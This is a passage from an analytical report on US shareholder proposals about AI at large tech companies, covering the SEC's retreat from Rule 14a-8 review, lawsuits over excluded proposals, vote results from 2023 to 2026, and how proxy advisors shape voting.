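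Companies did not exclude proposals much more often than before. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 notices of exclusion. Staff sent no-objection letters for 158 of them, companies withdrew 18, and companies had not asked for a response to the other 15. About 70% of proposals reached a vote, compared with 66% a year earlier. Atkins said that none of the "dire predictions" about the season had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*.

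Amazon's record is less reassuring for investors. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. Staff allowed five exclusions, filers withdrew three proposals, and the four that staff refused to exclude went on the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis concluded that the absence of staff review had significantly affected Amazon's ballot. Seven proposals are a small sample, and some might have failed under the old system too, but filers no longer had a comparable way to challenge an exclusion.

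The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other asset owners, asked the SEC in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) to reverse the policy by the end of the season. Staff instead stopped responding altogether. Since August 14, 2026, they have neither considered state-law arguments nor sent letters of no objection, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, Keel, May and colleagues expect this last step to matter little, because the letters of no objection involved no legal review.

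### Suing over an excluded proposal

A filer who disagrees with a company's decision to exclude a proposal must now either persuade the company to include it or file a lawsuit. Investors filed five such lawsuits within a month in early 2026, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

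Cleary Gottlieb's *Lawsuits Filed Under SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 No-Action Letter Process* (2026) describes the first three lawsuits. New York City pension funds sued the telecom company AT&T over a request for data on the diversity of its workforce. The Nathan Cummings Foundation sued Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, over a request to disclose political spending. Both companies had relied on the ordinary business ground to exclude the proposals. The third suit, against PepsiCo, concerned whether the company had properly notified a shareholder represented by an animal rights group. Two conservative investors also sued Airbnb, accusing it of wrongly excluding their proposals, but later dropped the case, according to Law360's *2 Conservative Airbnb Investors Drop Proxy Bias Suit*.

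By May the lawsuits had produced three federal court decisions on ordinary business and three settlements. Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, took them as evidence that the rule is unworkable in *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026). The cases equally support the narrower conclusion that lawsuits were rare while SEC staff offered a free decision and became more common once the staff stopped.

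The change favors wealthy filers. A large pension fund can pay for a federal lawsuit, but the legal fees would be many times the investment of someone with $2,000 of shares. Filers also have little time. On Alphabet's timetable, a filer who learned of an exclusion on February 3 would have less than twelve weeks to obtain a court order before the company published its proxy statement. However, a lawsuit also costs the company money and draws attention to the proposal it wanted to exclude, so the company has a reason to settle. Zepralka and colleagues found that the threat of litigation strongly influenced many companies' decisions in 2026.

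### The plan to rescind the rule

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. Its main argument is that Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it regulate how companies and others ask shareholders for their votes, does not let it decide which proposals a company must include.

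The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also argues on policy grounds that the original justifications for Rule 14a-8 are weaker today and that investors use it to influence companies in ways the SEC did not originally intend. It adds that the rule forces a federal agency to interpret state law and has kept states and companies from developing their own rules.

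A related change would affect proposals that investors present at a meeting without using Rule 14a-8. Under Rule 14a-4, a shareholder who sends voting materials to enough other holders can prevent management from voting shareholders' proxies on a proposal that is missing from the company's form. The SEC wants to let management vote these proxies as it likes unless the individual shareholder ticks a box to forbid it. If holders of 80% of the votes returned the company's form, and holders of a tenth of those votes ticked the box, management could cast the other 72% of all votes against a proposal that wasn't on the form.

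James McRitchie, who campaigns for shareholder rights, reports in *Lobby Day* (2026) that the SEC estimates the changes would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. He objects that the SEC put no monetary value on the rule's benefits. As evidence of such benefits, he cites research by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, who linked the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would explain. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $13 billion.

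This comparison overstates the case for AI proposals, because Cuñat and colleagues studied proposals about shareholders' rights, comparing those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. No AI proposal had won a majority by mid-2026, and median support that year was only about 10%. The research is a good reason to keep a rule that also lets governance proposals onto the ballot, but it does not show that a report on AI risk raises a company's value. The SEC's figure of $49,000 is also a weak argument about large AI developers, because the expense is trivial for them.

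Investor groups objected both to the proposal and to its legal basis. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the SEC that decades of court rulings support the rule, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes* (2026). The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and Trillium submitted early comments on the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). An investor coalition had already suggested a compromise in a July petition, ESG Dive reported. It asked the SEC to consider keeping the rule but abolishing the no-action process, which would spare SEC staff the work without removing investors' access to the ballot.

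Opposition also comes from the right. The National Legal and Policy Center asked Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot even if the federal rule disappeared. Mr. CorpGov (2026) reported in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* that Microsoft settled by agreeing to preserve that access through 2027.

The comment period closed on November 20, and the SEC had announced no final decision by early December. It could still vote before the 2027 meetings, leaving investors who had filed under the current rule unsure whether it protected them. McRitchie wants the SEC to apply the current rule to proposals already submitted. A final rule would probably face a lawsuit. Experts interviewed for *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) thought litigation could pause the rescission.

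The courts would have to interpret Section 14(a) for themselves, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If they rejected the SEC's legal argument, the agency would have to rely on its policy reasons, and the missing estimate of benefits would then matter more. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that helped shareholders nominate directors, finding that the agency had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects. Opponents of rescission could now make the same argument.

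### What would remain under state law

Without Rule 14a-8, shareholders could still raise proposals, but they would usually have to pay for more of the work themselves. Some of the other ways to raise them already exist.

| Method | What the investor would pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Access under company bylaws | Drafting the proposal and holding whatever stake the company requires | The company must agree to offer access |
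| Proposal from the floor | Legal advice on the advance notice, and attendance | Most shareholders vote before the meeting |
| The investor's own proxy card | Lawyers, an SEC filing, and delivery to holders of enough votes to pass the proposal | The change to Rule 14a-4 would weaken it |
| Binding bylaw | The cost of reaching voters, plus specialist legal advice and possibly a lawsuit | Courts may strike the bylaw down |
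| Campaign against directors | Letters, publicity and staff time | The vote cannot put a specific request to the board |

The first question under state law would be whether shareholders may vote on precatory (non-binding) proposals. Most listed US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where annual meetings may consider "proper business". Ising and colleagues, who work at a law firm that advises companies, think it is unsettled whether a precatory proposal qualifies. If Delaware's legislature or courts decided that it did not, a company could ignore the redrafted request on AI testing, however carefully it was worded.

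Since 2025, Texas has let eligible companies require anyone filing a shareholder proposal to have held at least $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of them, for six months. The $1 million is 500 times the lowest federal threshold. The filer must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which could cost far more than Rule 14a-8 filers pay now. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so this law could affect proposals about xAI. It is unclear how far Rule 14a-8 overrides such state restrictions while it remains in force. Investors fear a "race to the bottom", in which states compete for companies by making proposals harder to file.

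A company could also write its own version of Rule 14a-8 into its bylaws. Ising and colleagues suggest that such provisions should rely on measurable tests, such as the size of a holding, because the SEC would not be available to decide whether a proposal concerned ordinary business. Such tests would end many disputes over wording, but a high ownership requirement would shut out the religious investors and small advocacy groups that file proposals with modest stakes. At many companies the board can change the bylaws without a shareholder vote, so it could later withdraw this access.

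An investor can already bypass Rule 14a-8 by giving notice under a company's bylaws and presenting a proposal from the floor. A floor proposal alone is mostly symbolic, because few shareholders attend and management can vote most of the proxies it holds against it. An investor who also distributes a proxy card has a better chance. In 2024 the labor federation AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers did this at Warrior Met Coal, an Alabama mining company, sending their materials to holders of at least half the shares. The company effectively had to put all five of the non-binding proposals on its own proxy card to be able to vote its proxies on them. The planned change to Rule 14a-4 would remove much of the pressure on companies to list such proposals.

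Sending materials to shareholders would cost more at a large AI developer with many small shareholders. If an investor had to reach 500,000 accounts at $1 each, delivery alone would cost $500,000. That is much less than the $10.7 million Gantchev estimated for an average contest over board seats, but more than most groups that now file AI proposals could afford.

A binding bylaw would avoid the dispute over precatory proposals, but it could unlawfully constrain the board. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a proposed bylaw that would have made a software company reimburse shareholders for certain contests over board seats. The court held that shareholders could properly vote on the subject but that this bylaw would be unlawful, because it could force directors to pay even when their duties to the company required them to refuse. The court distinguished bylaws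 that set a procedure for the board from those that dictate a business decision. A bylaw that required a board committee to review each frontier model before release would therefore have a better chance than one that prohibited release for 90 days.

Shareholders can also campaign against the re-election of directors they hold responsible for AI oversight. They need no proposal for this, and since 2022 they have been able to collect proxies against a company's candidates without nominating their own. However, a board that loses support may not know whether shareholders wanted more testing, less spending on data centers or a different chief executive, unless the investors who ran the campaign tell the board publicly or privately.

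## What AI proposals have asked for and how shareholders voted

Most AI proposals at the largest developers have asked for a report, and a few have asked for changes to the board. None passed at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Amazon between 2023 and 2026. Support has fallen since 2024, although founders' votes make it look lower than it was among other shareholders.

### What filers asked for

Arjuna Capital, a US investment firm that often files proposals on social issues, brought a proposal on AI misinformation to a vote at Microsoft in December 2023. Its *Microsoft Misinformation Proposal* (2023) requested a yearly report on the risks of false information that people create or spread with AI, and on whether Microsoft's remedies worked. It also cited employees' worry that the company no longer had a dedicated team to connect its AI principles with product design. Shareholders at Alphabet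 and Meta voted on similar requests in 2024. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, raised the subject again at Alphabet in 2026.

The conservative National Legal and Policy Center filed data proposals at Alphabet and Meta that cover any "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI. That wording is broad enough to attract both investors who fear copyright lawsuits and those who care about privacy. Shareholders at Microsoft and Amazon have voted on similar requests.

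Religious investors have focused on human rights. At Microsoft, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, led a request for a report on whether the company can detect customers who use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) lists the Israeli military and US immigration authorities among the customers that concern the filers. The order and its 55 co-filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times the holdings of the previous year's filers. Other investors asked Alphabet to assess how AI-driven advertising affects human rights, and asked Meta to examine its use of people's chatbot conversations to personalize advertising.

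Requests about board oversight came from union-linked and church funds. The AFL-CIO, the US labor federation, asked Amazon in 2025 to commission an outside assessment of whether its board was set up to oversee the human rights risks of AI, according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025). In 2026, SHARE, a Canadian organization that represents institutional investors, asked Alphabet's board to add AI oversight to its audit committee's charter. SHARE filed the request for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada.

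In 2024 the AFL-CIO also asked Apple and Netflix, on workers' behalf, to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted. Glass Lewis links the proposals at media companies that year to the 2023 strikes by Hollywood actors and writers. In 2026 a shareholder asked Amazon to create an advisory council on AI with a focus on workers, and Walmart received a proposal about the effects of AI and automation on its workforce.

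Proposals about energy usually ask how a company will meet its climate commitments while its data centers use more electricity. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of current and former staff, backed such a request in 2025. According to *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026), the filers in 2026 were the nonprofit As You Sow, Trillium, the Catholic investor Mercy Investment Services and a Presbyterian body. As You Sow's Kelly Poole wants the companies to ensure that nobody builds new fossil fuel plants to supply their data centers, which is much more than the proposals request. Inspire Investing, a conservative Christian fund manager, asked Alphabet about the water its AI development uses.

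None of the proposals in the table below asked about loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer correct or shut down, or about catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Arjuna cited a news story in which Sam Altman admitted he was "a little bit scared" of AI, but asked only about misinformation. Filers probably preferred harms that had already led to lawsuits or press coverage, because other investors can recognize those as a cost to the company. The filing rules do not explain the gap, since most AI proposals reach the ballot. A pension fund with shares across the economy would have good reason to ask about a catastrophe, but none of the funds named here has put that question on a ballot.

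### Votes from 2023 to 2026

The percentages below leave out abstentions. Most come from the voting results that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon filed with the SEC.

| Company | Subject of the request | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI misinformation | 21.2% (2023), 18.7% (2024) |
| Microsoft | Training data | 36.2% (2024), 13.4% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Data centers in countries with poor human rights records | 33.6% (2023), 32.0% (2024), 27.5% (2025) |
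| Microsoft | Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% (2025) |
| Microsoft | AI tools for oil and gas production | 9.7% (2024), 8.8% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Censorship by generative AI | 0.7% (2025) |
| Alphabet | AI-driven advertising and human rights | 18.6% (2024), 14.3% (2025) |
| Alphabet | AI misinformation | 17.6% (2024), 9.3% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Training data | 12.4% (2025), 12.3% (2026) |
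| Alphabet | Climate goals and data centers | 8.2% (2025), 7.4% (2026) |
| Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | 7.4% (2024), 3.7% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Water use | 1.5% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% (2025) |
| Meta | Training data | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| Meta | Climate goals and data centers | 6.9% (2026) |
| Meta | Data from AI chatbots | 6.6% (2026) |
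| Amazon | Climate goals and data centers | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
| Amazon | Training data | 10.8% (2025) |
| Amazon | Board structure for AI oversight | 10.3% (2025) |
| Amazon | Workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% (2026) |
| Apple | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 37.5% (2024) |
| Netflix | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | 43.3% (2024) |

At Microsoft's most recent shareholder meeting, on December 5, 2025, shareholders rejected all six outside proposals. The two with the most support concerned human rights. According to GeekWire, one from an individual shareholder asked about data centers in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, and whether governments might use Microsoft's technology for surveillance or repression. The other was the Catholic order's request about customers' misuse, which will be on the ballot again at the 2026 meeting, due on December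 8.

Founder control explains only part of the difference in votes between companies. Support was highest at Netflix, Apple and Microsoft, where no founder controls the outcome. But Amazon has no controlling founder either, and its shareholders supported the request on training data about as much as shareholders at founder-controlled Meta did.

### Support among outside shareholders

Alphabet's vote on training data in June 2026 shows how much founder control can change a result. Shareholders cast 1,511 million votes for the proposal and 10,807 million against it. Support was therefore

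1,511 / (1,511 + 10,807) = 12.3%.

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the split between founders and other holders has to be an estimate. The company has 835.8 million ten-vote shares, which carry 8,358 million votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, assumes that the holders voted all of these shares and followed the board's recommendation. On that assumption, the holders of one-vote shares cast only 10,807 − 8,358 = 2,449 million votes against the proposal, and their support was

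1,511 / (1,511 + 2,449) = 38.2%.

The analysis puts the figure at 37.6% because it also counts abstentions.

This assumption gives the highest possible support among one-vote shares. If the holders of some ten-vote shares did not vote, more of the opposition must have come from one-vote shares, and if some voted in favor, fewer of the supporting votes came from one-vote shares. Founders and other insiders also don't own all the ten-vote shares. Alphabet's directors and executives had 54.3% of the total voting power, or about 7,700 million votes. Subtracting only those votes from the opposition gives support of 33%.

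A similar estimate for Meta is more reliable, because Zuckerberg holds most of the ten-vote shares and his vote is easy to guess. Mr. CorpGov, in *Meta AGM Results*, subtracted Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes from the opposition in May 2026. This raised the calculated support for the proposal on training data from 10.2% to 32.9%, and for the one on chatbots from 6.6% to 21.3%.

Outside shareholders had been more supportive two years earlier. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reports that the requests on AI misinformation won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes investors on technology issues, calculated these figures by excluding the votes of the founders and a small group of insiders. Without the votes of Alphabet's directors and executives, support for the 2026 proposal on the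 same subject was about 25%, so outside support there had fallen by almost half.

### Whether the training data proposal can return in 2027

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal on training data has enough support to be resubmitted in 2027. It uses thresholds of 5% after one year and 15% after three, but the SEC's rule already requires 15% after two votes.

Alphabet shareholders voted on oversight of AI data usage in 2025 and 2026. The subject was not among the fourteen proposals in Alphabet's 2024 voting results. The request in *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the proposal database of PRI, an international investor network, opens the same way in both years, so the filer could hardly argue that the two proposals covered different subjects. The proposal won 12.3% in 2026, short of the 15% it needed to prevent Alphabet from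 excluding it, so Alphabet can leave it out in 2027 and, unless the rule changes, in 2028 and 2029.

At the 2026 turnout, the proposal would have needed about 1,848 million votes in favor to reach 15%. If all the ten-vote shares opposed it, that would be 47% of the votes from one-vote shares. The percentage would be lower if every shareholder voted, because the estimate already assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares vote, while many outside shareholders don't.

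Starting in 2026, Alphabet could also exclude the other repeated AI proposals, on misinformation, audit committee oversight and climate goals, because each had been voted on at least twice and won less than 15%. At Microsoft, the proposals on training data and on oil and gas have also fallen below 15%. The proposal at Amazon on data centers and climate goals cleared that threshold with 18.4%, but it would need 25% in a third vote to remain eligible for resubmission. Filers can still submit proposals on different subjects, and one on loss of control would probably count as new.

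### Why average support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Shareholders became less supportive between 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 drop came mostly from a change in which proposals were on the ballot.

Support for repeated requests fell between 2024 and 2025. At Alphabet, support for the request on AI-driven advertising dropped from 18.6% to 14.3%. At Microsoft, a request for a report on training data received 36.2% in 2024 and 13.4% a year later. The titles differ, so a change in wording may explain part of that drop, but no founder's votes affected it. Some of the fall in the average may still come from which proposals came to a vote. All three AI proposals at Alphabet in 2024 received less than 21.4%, so that year's average depends heavily on votes at Amazon and Meta.

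Shareholder support fell for proposals on other subjects as well as AI. GeekWire (2025) reported that support at Amazon fell from 49% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2025 for a proposal on plastic packaging, and from 44% to 22% for one on warehouse conditions. Raimonde describes a political backlash against environmental and social investing, disappointment with its results, and a retreat by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. These causes fit the timing better than anything specific to AI, because support at Amazon began falling before most AI proposals existed.

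Support for some kinds of proposal held up. The vote for equal voting rights at Alphabet rose from 30.6% in 2025 to 31.1% in 2026. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies, found that governance proposals across the US market averaged 34% support, compared with 16% for environmental proposals and 15% for social ones. Conservative filers did not benefit from the backlash. Their proposals averaged 5% across the market, and their social proposals at technology companies averaged 2%. The National Legal and Policy Center's request on training data won much more support, perhaps because investors can back it without sharing the group's politics.

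Support for repeated requests hardly fell between 2025 and 2026. Averaging eight individual votes from 2025 and ten from 2026 reproduces the figures in the first row.

| Proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Average support, 2025 | Average support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI proposals | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Without proposals from the floor | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| The three AI requests on the ballot in both years | 14.1% | 13.6% |

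The three repeated requests concern training data at Alphabet and Meta and data centers at Amazon. Overall average support fell mostly because new requests, such as the one on water, drew little support and older ones drew less when resubmitted.

AI proposals also became more concentrated at companies where founders control the vote. Alphabet and Meta accounted for four of the seven in 2025 and eight of the nine in 2026, not counting proposals from the floor. Amazon's exclusions in 2026 may have contributed to this. The shift would have lowered average support somewhat even if no shareholder had changed their opinion.

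Proposals made from the floor distort the averages because they are not on the voting form and so receive almost no votes in favor. The proposal for a workers' council at Amazon, which received 0.001%, was almost certainly made this way. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists five shareholder proposals, including the council, but the printed ballot described by Boardroom Alpha (2026) has only the other four. In 2025 a proposal from the floor at Alphabet, about preloading AI apps on Android phones, received 342 votes in favor and more than 12.5 billion against. The Amazon vote is therefore almost no evidence of what investors think of a workers' council, although Glass Lewis treats it as a sign that they are reluctant to override a board on AI governance.

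Better disclosure by the companies may also explain the decline. Boards routinely argue that they already publish what the filers want, and some investors may agree. This is plausible for misinformation, on which Microsoft and Alphabet have published more since 2023. But Amazon made the same argument about data centers, and support was still nearly 20% in both years. Fund managers' written reasons for their votes would test this explanation better than the vote totals.

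### Why AI oversight at Alphabet won only 3.7%

SHARE's proposal would have made Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights. In PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filers objected that Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the charters of two board committees in October 2025, while it was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. Overseeing those rights had been a formal duty since 2020. They found it unclear whether anyone on the board was formally responsible for AI risks, and pointed out that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had assigned such risks to a committee.

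The board replied that its members already had enough technical expertise and that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Glass Lewis suggests that investors saw no clear problem for the proposal to solve. It also thinks some may have worried about giving an audit committee more work, since these committees have had to oversee many new risks in recent years. Alphabet's audit committee met thirteen times in 2025.

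The argument about workload is weaker than it looks. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists the same three directors on both committees, with Roger Ferguson chairing both, so they would have to find time for AI oversight whichever committee was responsible. For the same reason, moving AI into the audit committee's charter would not have added new expertise. The filers' best argument was about accountability, because a written duty makes it easier for shareholders and courts to ask what the directors did about it.

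Founder control explains why support for the proposal was so low, but not why it did worse than others on the same ballot. If all the ten-vote shares opposed it, about 11.6% of the other votes supported it, compared with 38% for the proposal on training data. The 11.6% is close to the 10.3% that the AFL-CIO's request on board structure received at Amazon in 2025. Outside shareholders at the two companies therefore seem to have had similar views on board oversight of AI, and to have been much less enthusiastic about it than about a report on data.

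In 2024, a filer had already made a similar request to Alphabet, asking for the audit committee's charter to cover AI and the company's AI Principles, its published rules for developing the technology. PRI records 7.4% support for that proposal. The later drop may be partly due to the new committee, since the board could now point to a body that dealt with risk. The general decline in support for social proposals probably contributed too.

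### What companies changed

Alphabet promised a separate committee for risk and compliance in 2025, when it settled a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its directors of failing to prevent antitrust violations. That lawsuit, rather than a vote on AI, led to the Risk and Compliance Committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits SHARE's proposal with moving the company before the vote, because the board had created the committee by then. But SHARE criticizes the committee's charter in the proposal, so the filers must have finished it after the committee existed. The 2024 proposal came earlier, but it received 7.4% of the vote and put little pressure on the board.

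Microsoft began publishing a yearly report on its responsible AI work in May 2024, five months after Arjuna's proposal won 21.2%. The vote probably didn't prompt the report, because Microsoft wrote in its reply to the proposal that it had promised the US government such a report in July 2023. GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety* reproduces the reply. Several other AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that month. The proposal may still have influenced how much Microsoft wrote about misinformation.

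In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its review of how the Israeli military had used its cloud services. The review found that the military had used them to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Press reports had led Microsoft to start the review before shareholders voted in December 2025, and employees had also protested. The 26.3% vote may still have made it harder for the company to keep the findings private. Investor Advocates for Social Justice considers the summary inadequate because it omits the review's method and does not address whether the military used the data to choose targets in Gaza. The filers have therefore submitted a similar proposal for another vote.

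The clearest concession to a filer was Microsoft's promise to preserve access to the ballot, reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). The promise was unrelated to AI and required little of Microsoft, which only had to keep an existing practice for a limited time.

Boards have conceded more on governance. Raimonde credits shareholder campaigns with prompting FedEx to review its executive severance policies and helping to persuade Netflix to elect its directors every year. Such requests are easier to satisfy than a demand for safer AI, because a company can change a written rule without slowing a product or spending much money. Governance proposals also tend to win far more votes.

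Some filers do not measure success by the vote. Poole told Raimonde that the purpose is to signal concern and teach other investors about the risks. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that drawing attention to a risk could affect the share price. Both claims are hard to check. Investors for Paris Compliance, which used similar methods to press Canadian companies to keep their climate promises, announced in May 2026 that it was closing, having concluded that investor pressure on voluntary commitments "only works at the margins".

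The voting record could understate the effect of AI proposals, because filers may withdraw a proposal before the vote if the company agrees to the request. But if about 90% of the AI proposals filed since 2024 reached a vote, few can have ended this way, since the remaining 10% includes withdrawals for any reason as well as proposals that companies excluded.

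## How proxy advisors and fund managers decide the vote

Where no founder controls the vote, a few large fund managers can decide whether a shareholder proposal passes. Many smaller managers follow the advice of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis, which dominate the market for proxy advice. Since 2025, federal and state officials have tried to reduce both firms' influence, and investors have begun to vote in more varied ways.

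### From a saver's money to a vote

When people invest through a fund, its manager votes the shares. The manager's stewardship team writes a voting policy, meets with companies and decides how to vote on difficult items. Before each annual meeting, a proxy advisor sends the team a report with a recommendation on every item. The team then enters its votes on an electronic platform, which the advisor often runs.

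BlackRock votes at well over 10,000 meetings a year, many in the same few weeks of spring. A small manager with shares in hundreds of companies cannot study every item. In a January 2026 speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, said that to cope, many managers use their proxy advisor's recommendation as their default vote. They can override it, but Daly noted that overriding any default takes a lot of effort.

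The largest managers mostly decide for themselves and use proxy advisors for research. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft's shares. A 2024 proposal requesting a report on training data won 36.2% of the vote. If holders of three quarters of the shares voted and all three managers opposed the proposal, the three would have cast about 27% of the votes, and almost half of the other votes would have been in favor. If the three had instead supported it, the proposal would have passed with about 63%.

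### How ISS and Glass Lewis judge AI proposals

ISS applies its general tests for social and environmental proposals to most requests about AI. The main test is whether the proposal would protect or increase shareholder value. ISS also considers whether the company already publishes the requested information, how its practices compare with competitors', and whether it has faced lawsuits or fines over the issue. ISS is less likely to support a request that is too burdensome or prescriptive.

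For 2026, ISS ended its policy of generally supporting proposals on human rights, climate change, diversity and political contributions, and began judging them case by case. Westcott thinks this mostly brought the written policy into line with what ISS was already recommending. The change affects several AI proposals because religious investors often present the misuse of AI as a human rights issue.

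ISS's recommendations at Alphabet in June 2026 show which requests passed its tests. The table's last column excludes the votes of Alphabet's directors and executives from the votes against each proposal and assumes the same turnout on each.

| Request | ISS recommendation | Support, all votes | Estimated support without directors and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on training data | For | 12.3% | 33% |
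| Report on AI misinformation | Against | 9.3% | 25% |
| Surveillance and censorship | Against | 6% | 16% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | Against | 3.7% | 10% |

ISS also backed the request on training data at Meta, but the request won only 10.2%. The misinformation request at Alphabet won a quarter of the outside vote without ISS's support, so evidently many investors decided for themselves.

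Glass Lewis added a policy on AI oversight to its standard US guidelines for 2025. It expects companies that develop or use AI to have a framework for managing the risks, but it does not normally oppose directors just because that framework is weak. If poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, Glass Lewis examines which directors were responsible and how the board responded, and may recommend votes against them.

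This policy gives boards little reason to prevent accidents. A near miss in testing would probably not count as material harm to shareholders, and neither would damage to the public that never led to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. A stricter policy would also have drawbacks, because analysts outside the company cannot easily tell a weak testing program from a strong one.

Campaigns against directors over AI have achieved little without the advisors' support. After Amazon left seven proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one on responsible AI, the union-backed SOC Investment Group urged shareholders to vote against members of its governance committee. ISS endorsed the directors, and according to Westcott they received between 90% and 94% of the vote.

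### How much a recommendation matters

Cooley compared average support in 2026 for shareholder proposals that ISS backed and those it did not. The figures cover the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies.

| Type of proposal | ISS in favor | ISS against |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 34% | 10% |
| Environmental | 33% | 14% |
| Governance | 41% | 17% |
| From opponents of social and environmental investing | 24% | 3% |

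The gap for social proposals is 24 percentage points, but Cooley warns that this is a correlation. ISS and its clients read the same proposals, and ISS consults its clients when it writes its policies. A well-drafted request about a real problem would probably win more votes than a poor one even if ISS published nothing.

Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen studied votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011 to separate the influence of ISS's recommendations from shareholders' independent agreement with them. At the time, ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its shareholder returns were below the median for its industry. Companies just above and just below the median were otherwise much alike, but ISS opposed the pay plan more often at those just below. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points. To illustrate the calculation with invented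 inputs, if being just below the median made a negative recommendation 20 percentage points more likely and lowered average support by 5 points, the recommendation itself would account for a fall of 5 / 0.20 = 25 points.

In 2010, Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan had estimated a smaller effect for uncontested director elections, with an ISS recommendation shifting 6–10% of the votes once they accounted for other things investors care about, such as a company's performance.

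ISS's influence on pay votes has probably declined since then. Cooley reports that pay plans averaged 94.4% support in 2026 when ISS backed them and 73.5% when it did not. Even though this gap of about 21 points includes cases where investors would have objected anyway, it is smaller than the effect Malenko and Shen attributed to ISS alone. Westcott says the decline is due to investors increasingly using their own methods to evaluate pay.

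With only about 20 AI proposals a year, researchers could hardly repeat the Malenko and Shen test on them. But a shift in ISS's recommendations may help explain why support for AI proposals fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Westcott's figures show how often ISS supported environmental and social proposals of all kinds:

| Year | All environmental and social proposals | Without those from conservative groups |
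|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 68% | 72% |
| 2022 | 55% | 62% |
| 2023 | 41% | 50% |
| 2024 | 43% | 55% |
| 2025 | 10% | 13% |
| 2026 | 13% | 18% |

If losing ISS's endorsement took away 10% of the outside vote from an AI proposal, total support would fall by a little under 4 points at Alphabet and about 3 at Meta, because the founders' votes do not change. At Amazon it could fall by up to 10 points. Average support at the three companies fell by almost 12 points, so the loss of ISS's endorsement could explain only part of the drop.

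ISS has less effect at companies that have recently listed. In 2026 it opposed 36.2% of board nominees at companies that had gone public since 2016, three times its rate across the Russell 3000, yet those companies' nominees averaged almost 93% support. Cooley says support is high because ownership is concentrated and because large investors often give a new company some years to change the arrangements it had when it listed.

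### How the three largest managers vote

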